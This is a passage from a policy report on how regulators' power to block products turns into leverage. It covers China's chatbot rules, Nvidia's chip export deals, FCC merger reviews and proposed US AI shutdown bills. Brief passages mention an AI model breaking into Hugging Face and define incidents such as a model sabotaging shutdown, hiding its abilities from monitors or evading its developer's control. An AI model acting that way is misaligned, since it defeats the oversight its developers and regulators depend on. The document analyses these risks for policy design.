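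The conditions appear in *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 "safety risks". The first group covers content that violates "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and anything that harms the national image. At least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

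Assessors also draw at least 300 questions from a bank of questions the model should refuse and 300 from a bank of questions it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

A chatbot could satisfy the ban on subversive answers by declining every political question. The cap on refusals prevents this, and The Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* reports that an earlier version of the rules introduced the cap for that purpose in 2024. Together, the two limits require a chatbot to discuss China's political system without harming the country's image, which leaves little room for anything but the official view.

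The regulator could have kept offending chatbots offline just by refusing to register them. Its conditions for registration also gave it chatbots that present the government's position to the public. *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Chinese models were more likely than others to refuse political questions or answer them inaccurately, and often echoed state narratives. Registration is probably only one cause, since these models also learn from a heavily censored internet.

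The filing conditions also affect companies other than the one that files. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an earlier document from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, required anyone building on another company's model to use one already on file. Developers also have to filter their training data long before they apply, much as American drug companies plan trials around what they expect the FDA to accept.

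The government's stated aims are to promote the healthy development of AI and to protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. Some of the rules plainly serve those aims. The 2025 standard requires companies to get consent before training on personal data, check models for hidden backdoors and let parents limit their children's use. The 2024 document also urged caution about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help to make biological weapons. But none of those dangers appears by name among the 31 risks that the tests must cover, whereas companies must have at least 200 banned keywords and 50 test questions for every political risk.

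The regulator still cannot make a company launch a chatbot. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that do not offer generative AI to the mainland public, and Bit Wise suggests that some developers may sell to businesses or launch abroad first. The standard's translators at Georgetown University also doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

### Selection and payment: Nvidia's sales to China

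Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with American limits on AI exports to China. According to Fortune (2025), the Trump administration signalled in late July 2025 that it would license H20 sales as part of a trade truce with Beijing. Nvidia did not agree to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue until August. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher, told Fortune that the payment was an add-on and an opportunity to raise money. On his account, officials had already decided that the sales were acceptable when they asked for a share.

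In December, Trump extended the approach to a more powerful chip, the H200, and raised the share to 25 per cent. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains how the government collects this share. Officials had previously presumed they would deny licences to sell the H200 to China. A rule of January 2026 replaced that presumption with case-by-case review, but required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips first. The chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for the test before going on to China, and the government charges a 25 per cent import tariff when they enter. Chips for American data centres and many other domestic uses are exempt.

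This indirect method matters because the law on export controls forbids any fee "in connection with" a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service treats it as an open question whether the arrangement breaks either rule. The tariff might also apply to some chips that stay in the country, and would not apply to chips made there. Lawfare argues that the arrangement is plainly illegal, since a percentage of sales is a fee whatever the government calls it.

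The earlier 15 per cent deal was even harder to examine. A Commerce Department official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not spell out the payment as a condition.

Case-by-case review also lets officials decide which Chinese companies get chips, and how many. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent were among the first to receive them, in August. The US was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. China also chose which companies could get chips, because it issued its own import licences case by case. The US government made similar choices that summer when it approved the first customers for the AI model Mythos 5.

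Refusing an export licence would only have kept Nvidia's chips out of China. By bargaining, the US government gained revenue that Congress had not voted for and a say in which foreign companies could build with American hardware. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion in one quarter. A 25 per cent charge on that amount would be $600 million.

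The Law Reporters' *Donald Trump's Unusual Nvidia Deal Raises New Corporate and National Security Risks* reports that officials defended the H20 sales by saying the added security risk was minimal, because the chip had already sold widely in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it Nvidia's "fourth-best chip" and said that the United States gained when Chinese firms relied on American technology. These are reasonable grounds for granting a licence, but they do not explain the payment. The payment did not make the chips any less useful to the Chinese military, and if the chips were safe to sell, the government had no security reason to withhold the licence in the first place.

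The US government could allow the sales and take a share of them, but unlike an order, these licences did not oblige Nvidia to keep selling. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped the shipments without giving a reason or saying whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Linkage: broadcasters and their regulator

American television stations need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and must renew it every eight years. A buyer needs the FCC's consent to take over a station, and the FCC must decide whether the transfer serves the public interest. The Communications Act of 1934 expressly denies the FCC any power of censorship, so it cannot order a newsroom to change its coverage.

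Politicians have long known that they can use the power to withhold a licence to get things they have no authority to order. In 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating the Watergate break-in, President Nixon said privately that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licences. Challengers with links to Nixon soon contested the licences of the Post's two Florida stations. The paper kept both licences after an expensive fight.

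The clearest recent case is the $8 billion merger of Paramount, which owns the CBS network, with the film company Skydance. In October 2024 Donald Trump, then a candidate, sued CBS over how it edited a *60 Minutes* interview with his opponent, Kamala Harris. A complaint to the FCC made a similar accusation. After the election Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, said the complaint would probably come up in the commission's review of the merger. The outgoing chairwoman dismissed the complaint, but Carr became chairman in January 2025 and the commission revived it within days.

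Many lawyers thought Trump's suit was weak, but on 1 July 2025 Paramount agreed to settle it for $16 million, with most of the money going towards his future presidential library. Three weeks later Skydance promised the FCC in writing that it would have no diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, would ensure that CBS's news and entertainment reflected a range of political viewpoints, and would employ an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias. The commission approved the merger on 24 July by two votes to one.

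Carr's justification was that Americans no longer trusted the national news media and that Skydance's commitments would bring needed change. Broadcasters use public airwaves, and the commission has to consider the public interest. Anna Gomez, who dissented, replied that the commission had imposed controls on editorial judgement that the First Amendment forbids. Paramount and Carr denied any connection between the lawsuit and the merger review, and nobody has published evidence of an explicit trade.

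The promises about news are easier to judge than the settlement because they appear in the FCC's own reasons for approving the deal. If it had blocked the merger, CBS would have stayed with its old owner and kept its old editorial practices. The FCC could not have ordered the network to appoint an ombudsman for bias, but it obtained one because the two companies needed its approval to merge.

In September 2025 Carr objected on a podcast to remarks by Jimmy Kimmel, a late-night host on ABC, about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," he said, and suggested that the FCC would have more work to do if companies didn't take action over Kimmel. Within hours Nexstar, which owns many ABC stations, announced that it would stop showing the programme, and ABC suspended it. Nexstar needed the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion purchase of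 a rival, though it said it had decided on its own. Carr denied threatening anyone's licence. After a public outcry and criticism from some Republican senators, ABC brought Kimmel back in less than a week.

Democrats have also used merger reviews to obtain unrelated benefits. When Comcast bought NBCUniversal in 2011, the FCC's conditions included cheap internet access for poor households. That was a worthier aim than influencing a news programme, but Comcast, too, agreed because it wanted the merger.

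The method works outside licensing too. Just Security describes the Trump administration's Compact for Higher Education, which offered universities better access to federal money in exchange for new obligations on a wide range of issues. The compact was formally voluntary, but the government also controlled the universities' research grants and their foreign students' visas.

### The Supreme Court on offers to look away

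*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a regulator who allegedly offered leniency instead of approval. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which was investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, endorsed for its members. Some of the policies broke state law by covering deliberate criminal acts. The NRA alleged that Vullo met executives from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, soon after a school shooting in February 2018. She allegedly told them she would be less interested in pursuing their other violations if they stopped insuring gun groups, especially the NRA.

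Vullo could have punished the unlawful policies without any bargain. The alleged offer would also have deprived the NRA of lawful insurance because of the views it promoted. All nine justices agreed that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment. The court treated an offer to overlook violations the same as a threat to prosecute them. Officials may criticise a group and enforce the law against it, but they may not use their power over one company to punish or suppress someone else's speech.

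The ruling is clearly relevant to a licensing board that wants a chatbot to speak more favorably of the president. But it protects speech, so it would probably not help a company forced to hand over a share of its revenue or cut its prices. It also did little for the NRA's claim against Vullo. In July 2025 a federal appeals court held that she was immune from the suit because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

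The NRA could sue because it was the target of the alleged deal and had nothing to gain from it. A company that wants an approval may have more to lose by suing. The Congressional Research Service notes that chipmakers may have no interest in challenging the 25 per cent charge, because the government could respond to a defeat by denying the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in January 2026, but asked only to see the company's records.

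### What made the bargains easy or hard

The three cases share five features that helped officials to get more than a refusal could give them.

| Feature | Chatbots in China | Nvidia's chips | Broadcast mergers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Officials can ask for more training until they are satisfied | Case-by-case review of sales | A broad "public interest" test |
| Secrecy | No published list of refusals | The 2025 payment did not appear in the licences | A published decision, after private meetings |
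| Cost of delay | No lawful public launch | Billions of dollars in sales | An $8 billion merger on hold |
| Repeated dealings | Later inspections and new filings | Further chips and buyers to license | Renewals every eight years, and later mergers |
| Lack of appeal | No formal refusal to contest | A win in court could end the sales | No decision to contest until the FCC acts |

The cost of delay is the most basic of these, because a company that loses nothing by waiting has no reason to make concessions for faster approval. This is why the same official may get large concessions from one applicant and none from another. Bit Wise's account suggests that a Chinese developer with overseas customers can afford to wait, whereas a start-up whose only product is a chatbot for the mainland public cannot.

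Repeated dealings with a regulator make a company cautious even when it has a strong case. The Chinese regulator began investigating AI applications in April 2026 and announced the first results in July, naming Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek among others, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). A developer that won an argument over one registration would soon face the same officials again. For the same reason, an official may not have to ask for anything. Skydance put its promises in a letter to the FCC, and any company that follows the news can work out what a regulator wants.

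Secrecy helps most when a demand would embarrass the official. Carr made his remarks about Kimmel in public, and viewers, senators and other broadcasters reacted within days. If he had made the same suggestion in a private call, Kimmel might have lost his programme without anyone outside the companies knowing why. But a government that is not embarrassed by its demands doesn't need secrecy. China publishes its political conditions, down to the number of test questions, and applies them to every chatbot. Clear rules make it harder to favour one company over another, but they don't stop a government from directing the whole industry.

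The American review of AI models in 2026 had all five features, but nobody has documented a demand there like those in the broadcasting and chip cases.

### Can bargaining make a product safe enough to allow?

Forbidding officials to bargain at all would make some products more dangerous. In the 0-to-10 example, the overseer got a safer release when it could set its own terms, and attaching conditions to an approval is a way to do that. The FDA does this when it approves a drug with a warning label, and patients would be worse off if the agency had to either ban the drug or approve it without the label.

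The H200 rule requires a laboratory test to check that a chip is no more powerful than the licence allows. This condition is relevant to safety, since the chips are controlled because of their power. The rule also imposes a 25 per cent charge, which does nothing for safety because it has no effect on what the chip can do. Even the test is open to suspicion, because a laboratory in Taiwan could presumably have run it. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the US government wanted the chips to pass through the United States so that it could tax them.

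One way to separate the two is to ask whether meeting the condition would reduce the danger that justified the veto. A demand for better protection against jailbreaks would pass this test, and a demand for a donation would fail. The test works well when everyone agrees what the danger is, but badly when the official also gets to define it. The title of the 2025 standard uses the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, and the standard counts harm to the national image as a safety risk, so the political conditions pass under that definition.

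American officials could stretch the word in the same way. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, imagines a government that first asks for guardrails against cyberweapons, then for proof that a model produces nothing officials consider harmful, and eventually for an explanation of why its answers conflict with federal policy. Loesel thinks any such checkpoint will inevitably become a political tool. Drug approval suggests a less gloomy view. The FDA has had a binding veto for more than sixty years, and well-documented abuses such as the Plan B refusal are rare. But the comparison is limited, because no laboratory test can decide whether a chatbot's answer about immigration is harmful.

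Linkage has a problem even when the public benefits, as poor households did from the Comcast merger. The official has to be willing to refuse, or at least delay, a product that is safe enough to approve, because otherwise the company would have no reason to agree to the demand. Some people would still defend linkage in such cases, because a company that gains from an approval can afford to give something back and Congress may be too slow to ask for it.

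Payment can also lead an official to approve something dangerous. In November 2026 The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the head of the export-control bureau had pressed his staff to approve the chip's export faster. He may have had other reasons. But a government that takes a quarter of the proceeds loses money whenever it follows its experts' advice to refuse a sale, and an AI regulator paid from the revenue of the models it approved would likewise lose money by refusing one.

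## What legal limits would keep a blocking power narrow?

Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would let a cabinet secretary shut down a dangerous AI model under a written procedure. The narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the secretary to identify a specific danger, justify the order and lift it once the danger has passed. Those rules would make it harder for the secretary to demand unrelated favours. But courts could not review whether the evidence supported the order for up to 45 days, and a developer can lose enough in that time to make major concessions.

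### The two bills and where they stand

The FRONTIER Act (2026) would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce. Its lead sponsors are Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Most of the bill consists of safety duties, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, traces the bill to an earlier draft of nearly 300 pages and calls the emergency power unique.

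The AI Kill Switch Act (2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power and require large AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their models. Its sponsors are Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Lieu's office cites the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face and the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of an export law against Anthropic.

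Neither bill would require developers to get a licence. They could still train and release models without asking permission, and the government would have to act to stop them.

Neither bill is law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pressing for a committee to take it up that month and for new language on containing models. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus in Congress and a president opposed to regulation. Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) reported that the chance to act before the November elections had almost passed. LaCasse's *Autonomous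 cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that three senators were negotiating a separate safety bill. Both House bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
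| What the order can do | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Require any "proportionate" action, including shutdown |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | None |
| Written reasons | A preliminary basis at first, then a full finding | A report to Congress, with no deadline |
| Burden of proof | On the Secretary | Not stated |
| Appeal to the department | Decision within 30 days | Decision within 5 days, with silence counting as refusal |
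| Appeal to a court | Only after a final order, with a narrow exception | At once, in the D.C. Circuit |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

### What counts as a danger

Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm to the national image, which Chinese regulators treat as a safety risk, would not qualify.

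The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so a present risk qualifies even if the disaster is not close. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon arguably poses a present risk for as long as it exists. A Secretary who read the definition that way could use an emergency power as a standing veto over the most capable models.

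The definition also excludes information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if they can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's argument that competing models could do the same as Fable might therefore have failed under this bill. The condition about sources makes some sense, because otherwise every developer of a dangerous model could excuse itself by pointing to the others.

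The AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident to have occurred. Incidents include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include events with no minimum harm, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. Incidents during structured testing do not count.

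Requiring an official to wait for an incident before blocking a model removes many pretexts, but also some of the best reasons for blocking one. If tests showed that an amateur could use a new chatbot to make a virus, the Secretary could do nothing until the model had misbehaved or people had died. Lieu's office presents the bill as a solution to the problems behind both of the summer's episodes, yet its emergency power would probably not have covered Fable, since nobody had reported any deaths, damage or loss of control.

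The harmless-looking incidents could instead make the power too broad. Capable models fairly often do something their developers did not intend, and some hide their reasoning from monitors. If each such case counts as an incident, the Secretary could find grounds for an order against almost any large developer. The main limit on the power would then be the requirement that the response be proportionate.

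### How long a developer would wait for a judge

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too pressing. The order expires after 45 days at most. To extend the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force, with a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary cannot restart the 45-day period without materially different facts.

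The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing and should get a decision within 30 days of asking. The Secretary must disclose all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it, which is a fairly low standard. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer. If a developer asks for a hearing on the first day and the department takes the full 30 days to decide, the provisional order lapses on day 37 unless a final order replaces it.

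Courts may not review or pause a provisional order until there is a final one. The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority under the bill, is unconstitutional. Read literally, the exception would not help a developer that accepted the law as constitutional but believed officials had used it to punish criticism. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as leaving no way to bring a constitutional claim, so they might hear the case anyway. If the Secretary lets a provisional order expire without making it final, ordinary judicial review never becomes available.

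The export controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have been imposed and lifted within one provisional order. The Secretary would have had to tell Anthropic the basis for the order and send Congress a copy within three days, which is more than the company received in June. But the bill requires public release only of final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind, so if the order had lapsed, the public might never have seen the government's reasons.

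At the $500 million a month assumed in the earlier example, 45 days would cost a developer about $750 million. The bill therefore limits what an official can extract, but the limit is high. An order normally also covers modified versions of a model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so the limit is higher if the order delays those later products.

The Kill Switch Act gives a company faster access to a judge but weaker protection in court. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not reply within five days, the bill treats the silence as a refusal, so the product stays shut down and the company gets no explanation. Under the drug law of 1938, silence counted as approval.

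The silence rule prevents the Secretary from stalling, and the company can go to the D.C. Circuit without waiting for a reply. But the bill does not set a deadline for the court, state who must prove what, or give the order an expiry date. A company could lose sales for as long as the case lasted, and the Secretary would have no duty to look at the evidence again.

### Where the bills go beyond a veto

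Under the Kill Switch Act, a company must be able to suspend any account that it or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of an incident, a violation of law or a breach of the terms of service. After an incident, the Secretary can order the company to suspend such accounts, which amounts to directive power over who gets the technology. The text does not require the account to be connected to the incident, though an unrelated suspension would be hard to call proportionate. Terms of service are often long and vague, so an official looking for a breach by a newspaper or an opposition party might well find one. Only the AI company can petition against the order, and it may not want to fight the government over one customer.

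The emergency clause is also open-ended. The Secretary can order "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and this action "may include" the listed shutdown measures, so other measures might be lawful too. A court would probably read the clause in light of the bill's subject, shutdown, but a determined Secretary could argue that retraining a model was proportionate. Replacing "may include" with "is limited to" would remove most of that risk.

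The FRONTIER Act limits the Secretary to suspending or restricting, so it could not support an order to build something. A restriction may apply to particular people, purposes or means of access, so the Secretary could cut off a criminal group while letting hospitals keep the model, which would do far less harm than a total shutdown. But the same wording would also let the Secretary bar everyone except a few chosen companies.

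A narrower clause could let officials exclude named users based on evidence about those users, but not let them restrict access to a list of approved users. If a model is too dangerous for general use but defenders still need it, a different body from the one that blocked it could choose who receives it, using published criteria. This would take longer, so some defenders would have to wait for tools they need.

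The bill's exclusivity rule, which addresses the kind of improvisation seen in June, would make section 8 the only way any federal official, including the president, could limit a developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other action taken on that ground. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the rule similarly.

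Whether the rule applies depends on the reason officials give for an order. If they cited an ordinary risk to national security instead of an imminent catastrophe, they could argue that the rule did not apply and use export controls as before. They would face fewer limits when the danger was smaller. To close this gap, the rule would have to cover every order that restricts a model because of what the model can do, with exceptions for matters such as sanctions on particular countries. A rule that broad might be harder to pass, because other departments would lose powers they already have.

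The duty to register could also grow into a review of the models themselves. Large developers would need a current disclosure statement, in a form the Commerce Department prescribes, before developing or operating a frontier model. The bill lists no reason for refusing a statement, and most of the required contents concern ownership and contact details. China's regulator turned a similar filing duty into a review of chatbots' output, so Congress would be wise to state that the department must accept any complete filing.

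### The European Commission's power to recall a model

The European Union already has a power of this kind. The Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules themselves. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 93 of the act lets the Commission ask a provider to meet its legal obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requests are effectively binding, since a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can require measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate".

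The European act defines systemic risk much more broadly than the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk. Its definition includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on "society as a whole", so it can cover dangers that a count of deaths would miss, such as a model that helps employers discriminate on a huge scale. A future Commission could also try to apply the definition to political answers it disliked.

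The Commission must give its reasons and normally hear the provider first, allowing at least ten working days for a response unless the matter is urgent. The provider can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The act does not set an expiry date for a restriction.

Before it demands anything, the Commission may also open a structured dialogue in which the provider offers safeguards, and it can then make those commitments binding. Although this involves bargaining, it ends in a formal decision tied to systemic risk, and a court can compare the commitments with that risk. Requiring a company to reduce a risk goes further than a refusal, but it is closer to imposing a safety duty on that company than to choosing its products.

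### A ban with nothing to negotiate

Congress could instead prohibit certain systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to a November article in Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

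A fixed prohibition gives officials less to trade, because they cannot offer permission the law does not let them grant. In the 0-to-10 example, the result is 0 whatever the developer offers. This protection disappears if officials can make exceptions. It weakens if they decide which systems have the forbidden traits, because a developer with a borderline system would still have a strong reason to please them.

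The ban would also be hard to adapt. Researchers might discover how to make a listed trait safe, or find that an unlisted trait was more dangerous. Either way, Congress would have to pass another law to update the list, and any of the many veto players in the legislative process could block it. Reason said in a headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI, which shows how much depends on the wording of the traits. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

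A ban makes most sense for something so dangerous that no safeguard would justify allowing it. Banning a model that better safeguards could make safe gives up the main advantage of a veto, which is that the developer can improve the model and try again.

### Prior restraint and Freedman v. Maryland

American courts have long experience with officials who can block things in advance, because many states and cities had film censors for decades. A prior restraint is an order that stops speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. The Supreme Court presumes that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

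Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed one without submitting it, and the state prosecuted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Under Maryland's system, an exhibitor whose film the board rejected had to bring the court case and persuade the judges. In one earlier case, the first ruling took four months and the final one six.

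The court allowed films to be licensed but required three safeguards. First, the censor must bear the burden of proving that the film is unprotected by the First Amendment. Second, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed period, and any restraint before the reviewing court rules can only preserve the status quo. Third, the reviewing court must decide promptly. The justices reasoned that a censor's job is to censor, so a censor is likely to care less about free expression than an independent judge.

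If all of this applied to AI models, both bills would face legal problems. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the Secretary, but the Secretary's own hearing officer hears the case. It sets a time limit but bars courts from reviewing the order during that time. The Kill Switch Act allows immediate court review, but the company must seek it, and the Act does not guarantee a prompt decision.

Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects an AI model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it probably protects the algorithms used to build a model and the text that people produce with one, but not the weights. They draw partly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who objected to needing a government licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed that the licensing rules were a prior restraint. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed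 about source code, and faulted the export rules for lacking Freedman's safeguards. It did not extend its ruling to object code, which instructs a machine and is hard for people to read. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the panel's decision is not binding.

Model weights are billions of numbers that, like object code, nobody reads to learn what a developer thinks. But a government that blocks a chatbot also stops people from using it to write and find information. Judges would probably ask why the government blocked it.

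If the government blocked a model because it could break into banks, a court might instead apply *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). In that case the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large gatherings in parks without following Freedman's procedure, because the rules did not depend on what anyone said there. The city still needed standards clear enough to guide its officials and let a court check their decisions. The FRONTIER Act would have a good chance of passing that test for final orders. But the government would face something much closer to the full presumption against prior restraint if it blocked a model because of its political answers.

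Mark and Scher conclude that courts would probably accept approval regulation for AI as an administrative prior restraint. They expect more trouble for a scheme that classified AI research as secret. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, which they doubt would be easy to prove for AI that might pursue the wrong goals.

Congress could adopt Freedman's safeguards whether or not the courts require them. They are meant to protect an applicant who cannot wait long for a decision from an official who has a reason to keep refusing. An AI developer is in the same position as that applicant.

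### What each safeguard prevents, and what it costs

If officials must point to a harm on a published list, they cannot treat an unwelcome opinion as a safety problem, and developers can find out what to fix before anyone objects. But officials may miss a danger that nobody put on the list. A strict list of known hazards might have forced Frances Kelsey to approve thalidomide. A list of outcomes, such as deaths and property damage, avoids much of this problem because officials do not have to predict how the harm will happen.

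The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to apply published testing methods before making a finding, but only if the department has published any. A Secretary can therefore keep more freedom by never publishing a method. A deadline for publishing the first set would fix this weakness without slowing an emergency response, because a provisional order does not need a technical assessment.

An expiry date limits what officials can extract from developers through delay. The restriction ends if officials do nothing, so they cannot hold a model back simply by ignoring the developer. In a real emergency, a missed deadline would allow a dangerous model to be released, though ninety days is long enough to make a careless lapse unlikely. Officials may also rush their work as the deadline approaches, as critics suspected the FDA of doing.

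Renewal is the harder problem because the FRONTIER Act allows any number of renewals, and each gives the Secretary another chance to suggest that a company might avoid the next one by cooperating more. Congress could let the Secretary act alone for the first period and require a judge's consent for any extension. The department would have had weeks to gather evidence by then, so the extra step would add little risk.

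Written reasons take little effort to produce, and they help even when officials are acting in bad faith. An official can always write down a respectable reason and hide the real one, but officials sometimes reveal the real one anyway, as Judge Lin found with the Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic. On the first day of an emergency, a short statement is enough, with a secret annex for anything that would help an attacker. Officials probably should not shut down a product that millions of people use if they cannot explain in a few sentences what they fear.

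The burden of proof is the safeguard with the most serious drawbacks. If developers must prove that their models are safe, officials can keep asking for one more test, as Chinese regulators can with a chatbot. If officials must prove that a model is dangerous, they may fail even when they are right, because current tests are unreliable and the developer knows far more about its model. The best compromise is to raise the standard of proof the longer a restriction lasts. Reasonable suspicion could justify a restriction of a few days, but one lasting months should need strong evidence. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by moving from a preliminary determination to a written finding, but it never requires more than "adequate" evidence at the hearing. For the most lethal risks, even a gradual standard may let through a model that officials should have stopped, which is a reason to give them full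 access to the developer's own test results.

A quick appeal does the most to weaken an official's threat, because the developer can refuse a demand and expect to lose days of sales instead of months. The appeal need not slow the response to an emergency if the order stays in force while judges consider it. Judges can examine secret evidence in private, and they may defer to officials on technical questions while still noticing when an order has no evidence behind it, so there is little reason to bar court review for the first 45 days. The main risk is that a judge wrongly lifts an order, which could not be undone if the developer then published the model's weights. The law could require courts to keep the ban on publishing weights in place until the appeal is over.

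An appeal is of limited use to a company that is afraid to bring one. Letting customers challenge an order would help, as would automatic review by a judge. Freedman's rule that the censor must go to court likewise gets an order reviewed without the company having to complain.

A ban on unrelated conditions would target linkage directly, but neither House bill contains an explicit one. The FRONTIER Act comes close, because the Secretary must rescind an order once the model no longer poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A Secretary who kept a repaired model off the market to obtain a donation would be breaking the law. But the bill also gives the developer a chance to fix the problem before any order is issued, and those talks would be private. An official could ask for a favour during them without the request appearing in the order.

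An explicit ban on seeking unrelated concessions would not hinder officials in an emergency, but it would be difficult to enforce. The ban on fees for export licences did not stop the government from taking a share of Nvidia's sales, and a ban on demands alone would miss promises that a company volunteers, as Skydance did. The law would have to forbid officials from asking for or accepting unrelated concessions, and require them to record every contact with the developer while an order is in force or under discussion. Rivals and customers should also be able to sue under it, because a developer that has just made concessions to escape an order is unlikely to complain.

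## Does it help to give several bodies a veto?

Giving several bodies a veto makes them less likely to let a dangerous model through but more likely to block a safe one. The extra protection depends on the bodies making different mistakes, and many of them would rely on the same tests. Each new veto also lets another official demand something in return for approval. Having several vetoes makes more sense when they cover the government's own use of AI, because each refusal then restrains officials and gives them no leverage over a company.

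### Three reviewers

Suppose three bodies review every frontier model. Each passes a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time and blocks a safe one 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If any one of them can block a release, a dangerous model gets through only when all three pass it, which happens 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But a safe model also needs all three to pass it, which happens 72.9 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the reviewers block 27.1 per cent of safe models.

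If two of three reviewers must agree to block a model, a dangerous model passes whenever at least two miss the danger, which happens 10.4 per cent of the time. They block 2.8 per cent of safe models. Both error rates are lower than a single reviewer's.

| Rule | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that reviewers block |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three can block | 0.8% | 27.1% |
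| Two of three must agree to block | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree to block | 48.8% | 0.1% |

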